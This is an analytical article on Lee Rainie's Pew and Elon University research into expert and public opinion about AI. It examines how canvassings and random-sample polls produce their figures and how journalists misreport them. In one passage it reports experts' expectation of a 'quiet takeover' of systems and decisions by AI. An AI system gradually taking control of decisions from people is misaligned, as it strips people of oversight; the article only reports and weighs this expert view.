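# Lee Rainie's influence on how journalists and policymakers gauge opinion about AI

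## Lee Rainie's work at Pew and Elon and the kinds of study he ran

Lee Rainie is an American researcher and former journalist who has spent a quarter of a century studying how people use digital technology and what they expect from it. He was the founding director of internet and technology research at Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization in Washington best known for its opinion polls, and now directs the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. Artificial intelligence has been one of his subjects since at least 2014 and his main subject since 2023. To study opinion about AI, he has questioned technology experts, whom he and his colleagues pick and invite, and polled the US public. Although they look alike in print, a figure of 60% from the experts and one of 60% from the public mean different things.

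### Career

Before moving into research, Rainie worked at the New York Daily News from 1975 to 1987 and then spent twelve years as managing editor of U.S. News & World Report. Around 2000, Pew hired him to start its Internet & American Life Project. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's biography, *Lee Rainie*, credits his team there with more than 850 reports in 24 years; Pew Research Center's own *Lee Rainie* gives the figure as "more than 800". The American Sociological Association gave him an award and called the work the "most authoritative source of reliable data" on how people use the internet and mobile devices and how these affect their lives. That praise was for measuring the effects of technology people already had, so it doesn't automatically apply to forecasts about AI.

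Dated documents show that Rainie joined Elon University in mid-2023 and became the public head of its renamed center in early 2024, though sources differ on when he moved. The Burnes Center for Social Change's *Lee Rainie* gives 2023 as the year he arrived as director, while Enterprise AI World's *Lee Rainie*, a conference biography, dates his start in the post to early 2024. The last report in Pew Research Center's list of his publications, *Lee Rainie*, came out on June 21, 2023. By August 1, the analyst firm Constellation Research was describing him as Pew's former director in *A futurist's capstone and AI's impact over the next decade* (2023). That October he helped lead a session at a United Nations forum in Kyoto as Elon's scholar-in-residence. Elon launched the renamed center on February 29, 2024, and Elon University's *The Future of AI*, a report on the event, dates his move into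 the director's role to the change of name.

In October 2026, Elon University announced on a staff news page, *Lee Rainie*, that Rainie had become a senior fellow at Northeastern University's Burnes Center, where he studies how public servants use AI. He remains director at Elon.

### The partnership with Janna Anderson

Rainie's connection with Elon began when Pew hired him, while his daughter was a student at the university. He told the futurist Tracey Follows on her podcast, *The Future of You*, that the faculty gave him an especially warm welcome when he visited because they hoped his old magazine would rank the school higher. He said the school did rise in the rankings, but for reasons unrelated to him. On those visits he met Janna Anderson, a professor of communications.

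Pew paid for two early studies by Anderson and her colleague Connie Ledoux Book, who is now Elon's president. In one, they observed how a single neighborhood used the internet; in the other, they collected predictions about the internet that Wired and the New York Times had printed between 1993 and 1995. In 2003 Anderson began to expand that collection into a database of more than 4,200 predictions from the early 1990s. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's history, Rainie had been reading similar work by Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT researcher who had reviewed old forecasts about the telephone. Rainie later judged the early internet forecasters "largely on the mark", partly because they knew what the laboratories were working on.

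In 2004 the futurist Bruce Sterling encouraged Rainie to question experts instead of relying on old clippings. Rainie and Anderson did so with a canvassing, which is an open invitation to chosen experts and their contacts to answer questions, mostly in writing. They published the first report in January 2005 and have continued the canvassings since.

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) counts 49 joint Pew–Elon reports between 2004 and 2023 and is numbered the 52nd in the series. The count of 52 includes three reports that Elon published without Pew, in February 2024, April 2025 and April 2026. A brochure that the Imagining the Digital Future Center issued at its launch counts 48 joint reports, one fewer than the 2026 paper, and attributes them to only 16 canvassings. One questionnaire could lead to several reports. In 2014 alone, Pew and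 Elon published seven about life in 2025, including one on AI and jobs.

"Rainie's survey" is shorthand for any of these reports, since Anderson has co-authored them from the beginning. She ran Elon's center, formerly called the Imagining the Internet Center, from 2000 to 2023. Rainie first funded the work from Pew and then led it with her, with help from other Pew staff. Anderson is now the center's senior researcher and the first-listed author of the 2025 and 2026 canvassing reports.

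Pew left the partnership when Rainie left Pew. Other people have continued Pew's own research on AI. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, asked how people would feel on learning that AI had contributed to a speech or a song, and Rainie had no part in that study. The concerned–excited question does date from his years at Pew, and Pew kept asking it after he left. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

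The main titles on AI are below. Most come from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's publication list. Pew and Elon ran the canvassings up to June 2023 jointly, and everything from February 2024 onward is Elon's.

- August 2014, canvassing: *AI, Robotics and the Future of Jobs*
- December 2018, canvassing: *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*
- June 2021, canvassing: *What is the Future of Ethical AI Design?*
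- February 2023, canvassing: *The Future of Human Agency*
- April 2023, public poll by Pew alone: *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*
- June 2023, canvassing, with 2035 as its horizon: *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes*
- February 2024, canvassing and public poll: Rainie and Anderson (2024), *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*
- April 2025, canvassing: Anderson and Rainie (2025), *The Future of Being Human*, which also goes by the title *Being Human in 2035*
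- September 2025, public poll: *Public's 2025 Views on Being Human in 2035*
- April 2026, canvassing: *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, by Anderson and Rainie
- September 2026, public polls: *The Rise of AI Companions*, and Rainie and Anderson (2026), *Human Purpose in Peril*
- October 2026, public poll: the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026)

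### Canvassings, public polls and researcher surveys

The percentages in a canvassing describe only the people who replied. A public poll surveys a sample that researchers choose and weight to represent a whole population, here US adults. A researcher survey goes to everyone on a defined list of people who publish or present work on AI. For instance, the group AI Impacts writes to people who have published at leading AI venues.

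Rainie's AI studies are public polls and canvassings of experts. The experts include academics, futurists, technologists, advocates and policy staff, and he says they lean more toward academic critics than toward the people who build the technology. The "experts" in his reports are therefore a different group from those in surveys of researchers.

An invented city shows how the numbers behave. Suppose it has 100,000 adults, and 40,000 of them worry about AI. A pollster draws 1,000 names by lottery, so that every adult has the same chance of selection. This is a random sample, and if all 1,000 answer, the share who worry will come out close to 40%. The margin of error expresses how close. The usual formula is

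1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who give a certain answer and n is the number of people who answer. With p at 0.4 and n at 1,000 it comes to 0.03, or three percentage points. If the pollster repeated the lottery many times, about 19 polls in 20 would land between 37% and 43%.

Now suppose that worried people are more willing to respond. Of 1,000 people invited, 400 are worried and 240 of them answer, while only 180 of the other 600 do. The response rate is the share of those invited who answered, here 420 out of 1,000, or 42%. But 240 of the 420 who answered are worried, which is 57%. With a margin of error of about five points, the pollster would report a range of 52% to 62%, when the true figure is 40%. The margin of error accounts for chance in who is sampled, but not for differences in who replies. A low response rate doesn't bias a poll by itself (if 42% of both groups had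 answered, the result would have been right), but it makes this kind of distortion possible. Pollsters correct some of it by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample matches the census. Since no census measures worry about AI, weighting helps only to the extent that worry is correlated with traits such as age and schooling.

The city's newspaper might instead post the question on its website and collect 5,000 answers, 3,500 of them from worried people. This is an opt-in sample, meaning that the respondents chose to take part rather than being selected at random. The 70% figure describes only those 5,000 readers. The formula doesn't apply because it requires random selection, and another 5,000 answers from the same website would not bring the figure closer to 40%.

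The median, or middle answer, also matters for forecasts. If the newspaper asks five engineers in which year AI will be able to do their jobs, and they answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2035. The average is 2047, later than four of the five expect, because one engineer said 2100.

Elon's first AI project used both of Rainie's methods. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,021 adults from a panel whose members it recruits by random selection, and Elon reported a margin of error of 3.2 points. Rainie and Anderson also heard from 328 experts and labeled those results non-scientific. Rainie described the limits of the expert method in an interview with Ross Dawson, *Lee Rainie on being human in 2035* (2025). He said that usually only 10 to 15% of the invited experts answer, that the group is "totally self-selecting", and that it has too few people from the global south. He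 summed up the method as "smart people riffing on the future". By contrast, he called a coming poll of American adults "a real scientific survey".

### Rainie's own views on AI

Rainie often speaks publicly about AI, and his opinions can be hard to separate from those he is reporting because he often moves between them within a few sentences. In 2023 he told Constellation Research that a "meta theme" of the experts' answers was the question of what humans are good for once machines can do so much. That question later became the title of a newspaper column, *In the age of AIs, what are humans good for?* Most of the column summarizes what canvassed experts fear for identity, free will and shared truth, and what they hope for in health and wealth. Rainie gives his own judgment only toward the end, where he says people will come to particularly value traits such as imagination, moral reasoning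 and empathy, which he calls unique to humans "(so far)".

He made a similar case in November 2024 to a conference of corporate knowledge managers. According to Elon University's *Rainie discusses the special value of human knowledge*, he argued that six kinds of human intelligence will become more valuable: reasoning, moral judgment, emotional intelligence, creativity, abstract thinking and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). This may well be right, but it is his own prediction, and no canvassing could establish it.

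Rainie himself worries about people losing their sense of purpose, as do many of the experts. He told Dawson that Americans take their identity from their jobs. He pointed to regions where suicide and addiction rose after factories closed as a warning of what can happen when people stop feeling needed. He did not predict mass unemployment. He said that as of 2025 there had been "more jobs than not", and that if he repeated the 2014 canvassing he would ask about the tasks inside a job, because a nurse or a clerk now does quite different work under the same title.

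Rainie was most explicit about agency and social ties when he spoke with Follows in 2026. He argued that social media companies built their systems to hold attention, and that AI agents add a greater danger because their makers optimize them for intimacy. An agent can act for someone only if that person trusts it with private information, and whoever controls the agent can exploit that trust. His remedy is for people to keep the final decision on the things that matter to them. He also expects people to struggle with the number of relationships they will have once the agents of individuals, companies and governments start dealing with one another. He is not opposed to AI, however. He described using it to find research on grief while he was writing the 2026 questionnaire, and he thinks it can help a curious person learn a great deal about almost any subject.

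The claim most relevant to AI risk comes from the experts surveyed in 2026. Rainie told Follows that they expect a quiet takeover of systems and decisions more than a single moment when a superhuman machine arrives. In Elon University's news release *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), Anderson attributed the same view to the experts. Rainie called the argument "reasonable", so he is at least sympathetic to it. The experts also called for institutions to respond, which surprised Rainie because he had written the questions with individual resilience in mind.

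Rainie also called the resulting report a "mini manifesto" in a different voice from its predecessors. He insisted in the same conversation that no agenda drives the work, and there is no reason to doubt his sincerity. Still, writing a manifesto involves selecting and advocating in a way that tabulating percentages does not. Follows, who interviewed him, is also one of the canvassed experts, and Rainie credited her 2025 answer with giving him the topic for 2026.

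Rainie told Dawson that some of the best predictors in the canvassings are foxes rather than hedgehogs, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms for thinkers with many ideas and thinkers with one big one. Rainie's foxes are generalists who can approach a question from several angles and have no fixed opinion on whether things will end well or badly. This seems slightly at odds with his explanation that the forecasts of the early 1990s were good because the forecasters knew what was coming out of the labs. The two views may be compatible if technical experts know what is about to exist and generalists have a better sense of what people will do with it. But he gave Dawson no scores for either group. He listed successes, such as predicting the rise of mobile connectivity and of violent extremist groups online, admitted to "some clunkers", and said that apart from one report he and his colleagues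 had mostly looked back at old predictions for their own amusement. Until someone scores those predictions by type of respondent, the case for generalists rests on the impression Rainie formed from reading a great many answers.

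## How the expert canvassings and public polls produce their figures

### Who receives and answers a canvassing

Rainie and Anderson begin each canvassing with a mailing list that has grown from study to study. It includes people they found for earlier rounds, some of the forecasters of the early 1990s, and new people chosen for the topic. For the 2018 canvassing on AI, they invited AI researchers and business leaders from places such as MIT, Google and Microsoft, according to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018). They also invited people in internet governance bodies, government staff, graduate students, civil society groups, and academics in fields from anthropology to law. Everyone received a link to an online questionnaire and was encouraged to share it, which a small percentage did.

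About half the list for the 2025–26 round was new. Anderson and Rainie had added 2,000 people in the second half of 2025, and they made a point of inviting scholars of resilience, that year's topic. Changing the list is sensible for collecting ideas, but it means that successive rounds go to different groups, so a shift in the percentages may come from the new list rather than from anyone changing their mind.

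| | 2018 | 2022–23 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 | more than 4,000 |
| Answered at least one question | 985 | 305 | 386 |
| Response rate, at most | 9.9% | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| In North America, among those who gave a location | about 70% | 72% | 62% |

The response rates in the table are upper bounds, because "more than 10,000" gives only a minimum for the number of people invited, and anyone who got the link from a colleague counts among those who answered but not among those invited. All three rates are below the 10 to 15% that Rainie told Dawson were typical.

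Most respondents to the canvassings are academics or people who analyze technology for a living. In the 2022–23 round, reported in Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes*, 37% of those who named a field were professors or teachers, 18% were futurists or consultants, and 15.5% were research scientists. Another 7% were advocates, 5% were entrepreneurs or business leaders, and 4% were pioneers of the internet or of online tools. Technology developers and administrators made up 6.5%, fewer than 20 people. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, took part in that round, but the percentages reported for each answer weight all respondents equally, regardless of expertise.

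### What the experts' percentages count

The 2018 questionnaire had one multiple-choice question about AI, which described two possible futures for 2030. In one, AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them" and most people would be better off. In the other, it would "lessen human autonomy and agency" so much that most people would not be better off. Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, reported that 63% expected most people to be better off and 37% did not. These shares add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out the 25 of the 979 respondents who picked neither answer. With those 25 included, the hopeful share is about 61%.

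The question asked about welfare and autonomy together, so an expert who expected people to be healthier and richer but less free had no answer that fit. The answer choices also hid differences that appear in the written replies. Greg Shannon, a computer security scientist at Carnegie Mellon, thought good effects would outnumber bad ones by four to one, and by two to one in the long term. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought a better world more likely than not, but said the right question was what people will choose to do, not what will happen. Both would presumably count toward the 63%. Anderson and colleagues also reported that most respondents, including optimists, were concerned about AI's long-term effects on "the essential elements of being human".

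In 2025–26 the experts answered four closed questions about AI's future role before the essay question. The best-known result is that 82% expect AI to play a significantly larger part in daily life and key systems within ten years. Only about 330 to 360 people answered each question, so the 82% represents about 270 to 295 people.

Another 56% said that by the time this happens, AI will "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Someone who thinks recommendation software will nudge most purchases could tick the same box as someone who expects machines to run the economy, so the 56% figure doesn't show how many expect control.

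The remaining headline figure is that 45% expect people to be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient. But 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" resilient. The executive summary lists the 45% first, under the label "Resilience worries", and rounds the larger group to "about half". The summary also differs from the question-by-question results in two places. It reports that 13% of the experts expect the big change in 20 to 30 years, but they chose 10 to 20 years. It also has slightly more experts predicting satisfaction with AI than dissatisfaction (33% to 31%), while the detailed results have slightly fewer (31% to 32%). These are small slips, but the detailed results at the back are the better source for quoting figures.

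### From essays to themes

The essays are the main product of a canvassing. In 2025–26, 251 people wrote at least a sentence or two, and Anderson and Rainie had more than 300 pages to sort. They asked language models to suggest broad themes and ways to organize the essays, but they say the models contributed nothing substantial and that they did the analysis and writing themselves. Of the 197 experts who answered a question about using language models for their own responses, 19% said they had used one somewhat and 7% said it had made a significant difference.

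The lack of counts matters more than the use of language models. In 2018 Anderson and colleagues grouped the experts' concerns under five headings: loss of control over one's life, abuse of data, job loss, dependence on machines, and "mayhem", which covered autonomous weapons, cybercrime and propaganda. They introduced these with words like "many" and "some", so a reader can't tell whether autonomous weapons worried 20 respondents or 200. The 2026 summary has the same problem.

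It also opens with a stronger claim, that the "vast majority" of expert respondents want a highly coordinated "resilience infrastructure" for the AI age. None of the published closed questions covered this, so the claim has to rest on the written answers. Only 251 of the 386 participants (65%) wrote one, so even if all of them had called for such an infrastructure, they would be a majority of the respondents but hardly a vast one. The essay prompt also encouraged this answer. It invited those who expected a much larger role for AI to say, among other things, "What actions must we take right now" to reinforce resilience. An expert who thought people would adjust well without special action had to argue against the premise.

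Pew and Elon are open about how little these percentages can be generalized. Pew called the 2018 results "not projectable to any population" beyond the respondents and repeated the warning in 2023, and Anderson and Rainie describe the 2026 canvassing as non-scientific. The Elon center's stated mission is to share "a diverse range of opinions and ideas", which doesn't require a random sample. An essay describing a danger that nobody else has noticed is no less useful if the other 385 respondents disagree with it.

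This is a good defense of the essays but not of the percentages. Anderson and Rainie call the closed questions "preliminary", something for respondents to consider before they start writing, and they are harmless for that purpose. But the 2026 summary gives the 82% figure in its first paragraph and lists the other percentages before the themes. A reader who skips the method notes will naturally take the 82% as a finding about experts in general.

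### Pew's panel and the concerned–excited question

Pew conducts its public polls with a standing group of respondents, the American Trends Panel. About once a year it recruits panelists by mailing letters to a random sample of households from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90 to 98% of the population. In each household it selects the adult with the next birthday, so that the person who most enjoys surveys isn't automatically chosen. Panelists answer online or by telephone and receive $5 to $15.

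Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, describe a February 2026 wave in which 5,119 of the 5,854 panelists sampled took part, a response rate of 87%. They put the cumulative response rate at 3% after accounting for the many people who never join the panel and for others who later drop out.

That is about the same as the 2022–23 canvassing, but Pew can do more about it. Because Pew draws addresses at random, it knows each panelist's chance of entering the panel, and it starts by weighting people accordingly. It then weights the panel to match the population, repeats this for those who completed the particular survey, and caps the most extreme weights. Rainie and Anderson can't do any of this, since there is no census of technology experts to match. Weighting makes the results somewhat less precise, so Pew reports a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for 5,119 people,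 while the simple formula gives 1.4.

Weighting can't rule out that worried people are more willing to join the panel, but comparing polls gives some reassurance. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared Pew's figures with those of four other pollsters that also sample at random. One of them, Quinnipiac, has no panel and calls randomly generated telephone numbers instead. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. Roser left out opt-in polls and illustrated why with one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% when it put the same question to its panel. This suggests that random recruitment is worth having even when few people respond, though one extreme case doesn't prove that Pew is right about AI.

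Pew has put the concerned–excited question to the panel six times. It varies which of the two one-sided answers comes first and always puts "equally concerned and excited" last. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
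| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Most of it came from the middle category, which fell ten points, while the excited group fell five. The overall figures have barely moved since then, and the latest survey, of 3,488 adults, has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew changed the wording once, dropping a 2021 version that referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Concern rose by only one point with that change, so it can't explain the later jump.

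The overall figure has been flat since 2023, but opinion has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the results down by age. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

The 2022–23 canvassing ended with a question similar to the one in Pew's polls, and the experts' answers nearly matched the public's. Among the experts, 37% were more concerned than excited, 42% equally both, and 18% more excited. In Pew's December 2022 poll, which finished nine days before the canvassing opened, the public split 38%, 46% and 15%. The match may be a coincidence, because the experts were giving their feelings about all digital technology in 2035, not about AI in daily life, and had two further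 answers to choose from. Within eight months, concern among the public had risen by 14 points, so the match would have lasted only if concern among the experts had risen just as much.

### Elon's polls and the missing middle answer

In May 2026 Elon University polled 1,505 US adults, of whom 1,163 use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The title of Rainie and Anderson's report, *Human Purpose in Peril*, is based on a question that asked people to choose between two statements. In response, 64% said AI will undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning "by replacing human beings in most tasks", while 36% said it will help people find greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks".

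The shares add up to 100% because the published choice has no middle answer. People who expect some of each, or who have never thought about it, are counted on one side or the other. The statements also start from different premises. In the gloomy one AI *replaces* people in most tasks, and in the hopeful one it *frees* them from *routine* tasks. Someone who expects AI to replace people but thinks they will cope, perhaps by finding meaning in family or religion, has no statement to agree with.

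Another item in the same poll let people avoid choosing a side. Rainie and Anderson asked how confident people are that others will keep their motivation and sense of purpose as AI advances. On this item, 46% were not confident, 15% were, and 39% were in neither group. Pessimists fell short of the majority they had on the forced choice, but they outnumbered optimists by about three to one, compared with less than two to one on that question. The two items don't measure exactly the same thing, and a proper test of the framing effect would give each version to a random half of the sample.

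Still, Roser found the same pattern across pollsters. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% choose, and people who are more concerned outnumber those who are more excited by over five to one. Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm or more good, and the gap was narrower, with 55% saying harm and 34% saying good. It seems safe to conclude that more Americans are pessimistic than optimistic about AI and human purpose. The 64% figure is much less certain, because it depends on the two sentences Elon wrote.

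Rainie presented the poll as evidence that Americans "share some of the core concerns" of the experts in the April canvassing. The two groups' concerns do point in the same direction, but the experts raised theirs in their own words, while the public mostly reacted to sentences and lists that Elon supplied. The poll also includes results that complicate its gloomy title. Among all adults, 55% are not confident that people will retain the ability to think critically. Yet when Rainie and Anderson asked language model users to rate the effect on their own critical thinking, 42% reported improvement and only 8% reported decline. People may be overrating themselves, or they may be too pessimistic about everyone else. The poll can't show which, because it measured attitudes and not critical thinking itself.

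Elon University published two more polls in the autumn. According to *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with language models. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider their AI a friend. In the October report on work, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 83% of adults expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. In Pew's survey, McClain and Park found that a much smaller share, 71%, expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The wording may account for much of the gap, because Pew let people answer that AI would make little difference or that they weren't sure, and 24% did.

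### The same twelve traits, put to experts and the public

Elon came closest to a direct comparison of experts and the public in 2025. In that year's canvassing, Anderson and Rainie asked experts how AI would affect twelve human traits by 2035, including empathy and curiosity. On balance, the experts were negative about AI's effect on nine. Elon then polled the public on the subject, and the public was negative about all twelve. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) reports that the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,005 adults from a randomly recruited panel between July 17 and 20, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

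The American public was negative about more of the traits than this particular group of experts, but that does not establish that ordinary people are more afraid of AI than those who understand it. The public result is reasonably reliable, but a different mailing list might have produced seven negative traits or eleven among the experts. Counting traits is also a crude measure, because a two-point lead for the pessimists counts as much as a forty-point lead. To find out whether the public is gloomier than AI experts in general, a pollster would have to define who the experts are before inviting them, as Pew did for its 2024 survey of people who work on AI.

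## How the figures reach news reports, scholarship and policy documents

Most people who see Rainie's figures probably see them in a news story, and the reporter may have read only a press release or an executive summary. These documents therefore affect public understanding more than the method notes do.

### The 2018 canvassing in the press

Pew and Elon published their 2018 canvassing on AI on December 10, timing it for a conference in San Jose that featured internet pioneers and United Nations officials. Elon announced the results in *Elon's Imagining the Internet Center & Pew Research Center release new study*, writing in the subheading that it and Pew had "surveyed nearly 1,000 leading technologists". In the text, Elon called the same exercise an "extensive, non-scientific canvassing" and warned readers not to project the results onto anyone but the respondents. Elon also titled its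 web page on the canvassing *Survey X* (2018), so reporters who called it a "survey" were using Elon's own term.

Reporters could lead with the 63% who expected AI to leave most people better off by 2030 or with the 37% who did not. The Hill's *Pew study* led with the optimistic majority. Fortune and VentureBeat led with the pessimists, Fortune in Kelleher's (2018) *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*. The science site Phys.org republished USA Today's *Pew study* (2018) under a headline about AI mostly making us better off. South China Morning Post's *AI in 2030* has nearly the same text, but its editors ran it under the gloomier line "Only two-thirds said yes". Digital Watch's *Study looks into the effect of AI on the future of humans*, written for people who follow digital policy, gave neither percentage. It reported only that experts thought AI would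 make most people better off but had concerns, in the same words that open Elon's announcement.

| Story | Name for the respondents | Name for the study | Shares reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | experts | study; "canvassed" | nearly two-thirds and a third |
| The Hill | AI experts | study | 63% and 37% |
| Kelleher | AI experts, tech experts | "surveyed" | 63% and 37% |
| VentureBeat | technologists | survey | 37% only |
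| Digital Watch | experts | survey | neither |

None of the six outlets told readers that the canvassing was non-scientific or explained how Pew and Elon found the respondents. USA Today and the South China Morning Post came closest by keeping the verb "canvassed", but few readers would guess from it that the percentages describe only the people who replied.

VentureBeat led with the smaller number, which is an ordinary editorial choice if readers also get the larger one, but its story never gave the larger one. Its reporter also quoted Vint Cerf, a Google vice president, on AI's "abuses and bugs, some harmful", but cut the end of his sentence, where he said he saw these technologies as constructive on the whole. The story also describes Janna Anderson, who ran the study with Rainie, as one of the study's respondents.

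Kelleher misstated the pessimists' answer when he wrote in his opening sentence that more than a third feared AI would leave humanity "worse off". They had chosen an answer saying that most people would not be *better* off, which someone who expects the gains and losses to cancel out could also choose. The questionnaire contributed to the error, because the same answer referred to AI lessening human autonomy. Kelleher gave the correct wording two paragraphs later.

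The label "AI experts" is harder to excuse. Of the 519 respondents who gave details about themselves in Anderson and colleagues' report, a third were professors or teachers, 17% were research scientists and 13% were futurists or consultants. Only 8% were technology developers or administrators, so even Elon University's phrase "leading technologists" overstated the group's technical background. Some respondents did work on AI, but the list of prominent participants also includes the chief financial officer of Netflix and a senior editor at The Economist. A reader of The Hill would reasonably have concluded that most of the people building AI expected it to turn out well, which the canvassing could not establish.

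Rainie told USA Today that the answers had a consistent message, that "some good things would emerge and there were some problems to worry about". His summary is less striking than either percentage but represents the answers more fairly, since most of the optimists also had worries.

### The 2026 canvassing and the errors in its summary

Elon sent reporters a five-page press release, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *New Report* (2026), for the April 2026 canvassing. The finding that 82% expect AI to play a significantly larger role within ten years is in its second sentence. The release uses the word "canvassing" on the first page but mentions only on the last page that the sample was non-random. It omits the word "non-scientific" and the number of people Elon had invited. Both are in the executive summary, although Anderson and Rainie begin it by calling the study "a 2026 survey".

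The Center Square, a news service, covered the report in *Coordinated resilience infrastructure is needed in age of AI*. Its reporter attributed the 82% figure to "a survey" and, one paragraph later, called the study a "nonscientific canvass", a contradiction already present in Elon's summary. The reporter also wrote that Elon had invited more than 4,000 people and that 386 had answered, so readers could work out that fewer than one in ten had replied. None of the six outlets gave readers that much information in 2018.

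The reporter evidently took these details from the executive summary, along with its two errors. The Center Square gave the wrong period for the 13% who expect the big change later, and wrongly reported that more experts predicted satisfaction with AI than dissatisfaction. Catching either error required checking the question-by-question results. The same text ran on the websites of Columbia Gorge News and the radio station AM 570 The Answer, so counting outlets would overstate how many journalists had looked at the study.

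### Public polls in the press

Reporters find public polls easier to describe, since a poll comes with a sample size and a margin of error. They still make mistakes. In April 2024, Rainie and Husser (2024), in *AI & Politics ‘24*, asked 1,020 US adults from a randomly recruited Ipsos panel about that year's presidential election. The poll has a margin of error of 3.2 points. They asked how likely it was that each of three uses of AI would affect the outcome:

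- manipulating social media: 73% said very or somewhat likely
- generating fake information, video or audio: 70%
- targeting some voters to convince them not to vote: 62%

The headline figure was 78%, higher than any of these, because it counts everyone who gave that answer at least once, including people who thought a single abuse "somewhat" likely and dismissed the others. Adding up answers this way is legitimate, but a reader who sees only the total will probably imagine more alarm than there was. When Rainie and Husser asked directly whether AI would help or hurt the election process, 39% said it would hurt, 5% said it would help, and 37% were not sure.

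The Washington Times (2024) reported the poll in May, crediting The Center Square for the 78%. It gave the sample size, dates and margin of error. But it described people who thought abuse *likely* as "apprehensive" about it, a small change, and it got one result wrong. It reported that 69% lacked confidence in their own ability to identify fake photos, when 69% lacked confidence in *most voters'* ability and 45% in their own. The article therefore missed one of the poll's more interesting findings, that people are much more confident in their own ability to identify fake photos than in other people's.

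The Washington Times also reported that 23% of participants had used a language model or chatbot. It copied that number correctly from Rainie and Husser's summary, but their chart shows that 41% of those who had heard at least a little about AI had used one. Since 90% of adults had heard that much, that comes to about 37% of all adults. As with the 2026 canvassing, the reporter would have needed to check the summary against the detailed results to catch the discrepancy.

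The press has cited Pew's concerned–excited question for longer than any single Elon poll. Shaw (2023) covered it for Fox News in *Increasing number of Americans say they are more concerned than excited*, when the concerned group had just risen from 38% to 52%. He reported the figures for all three answers along with the earlier results, and reasonably called the growth dramatic.

By August 2026 the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% again, and McClain and Park focused on the growing concern among young adults. TechSpot's *Pew survey* instead put the overall figure in its headline, saying that 52% of Americans are "now" more concerned than excited. The word "now" implies a change, but the figure was the same three years earlier. A picture caption in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* describes Americans as "getting more concerned",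 but overall concern had risen by two points since June 2025, which could be chance. TechRadar's headline also omits the survey question's comparison between concern and excitement. The 37% who are equally concerned and excited are concerned too, so the share of Americans with *some* concern is far above half.

### Contributors who publicize the reports

People who answer canvassings also help spread them. Clifford Lynch, then director of the Coalition for Networked Information, recommended Elon's February 2024 report on AI to his readers, disclosed that he was one of its nearly 300 contributors, and named the chapter that contained his answer. Lunenfeld (2026), in *Latest Elon AI Report*, told readers of his blog that Elon had asked him to take part and quoted what he had written. The futurist Gerd Leonhard (2026), in *The rise of Super-Stupidity, the End of Solitude and more*, disclosed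 that he had contributed and described the report as "less like a survey and more like an ontological map of our near future".

These people were open about their part, and there is nothing improper in recommending a report they contributed to. But their posts are poor evidence that the report impressed anyone outside the project. The same caution applies to some of the interviews. The experts Elon quoted in its press release include Tracey Follows, who discussed the 2026 report with Rainie in *Human Resilience in the AI Age*, an episode of her podcast, and Ray Wang, who chairs Constellation Research, the firm that interviewed Rainie in 2023. Elon had also quoted Wang in its 2018 announcement. Unlike a public poll, a canvassing has several hundred contributors who could publicize it, many of them with newsletters, podcasts or consulting clients.

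Some contributors work in government. The prominent participants in 2018 included the director of the OECD's directorate for science, technology and innovation and the vice-director of Switzerland's communications regulator. Others had ties to the US Department of Energy, the Council of Europe and the telecommunications regulator of Vanuatu. Officials who answer a questionnaire have at least heard of the study, and may well read the result. Their participation means that they influenced the report, but a list of participants can't show whether it influenced them in turn.

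### Citations, reasons and changed decisions

A citation shows that a writer knew of a study. A writer who gives the study's figure as a reason for doing something provides better evidence of influence. Showing that the figure changed a decision requires some sign that the decision would otherwise have gone differently, such as an official's own account or a draft that officials rewrote after seeing the number.

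The clearest example in scholarship is a passing citation in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports the researcher surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2022 and 2023. Its introduction lists the 2018 canvassing among "previous surveys of AI experts", next to studies of people who publish on AI, but takes no figure from it. The citation shows that specialists know the canvassing exists, though it also repeats the labelling error made by The Hill and Fortune. A 2019 report on American attitudes to AI also lists a Rainie publication in its bibliography, but that is a 2015 Pew report on science in general, which he wrote with Cary Funk.

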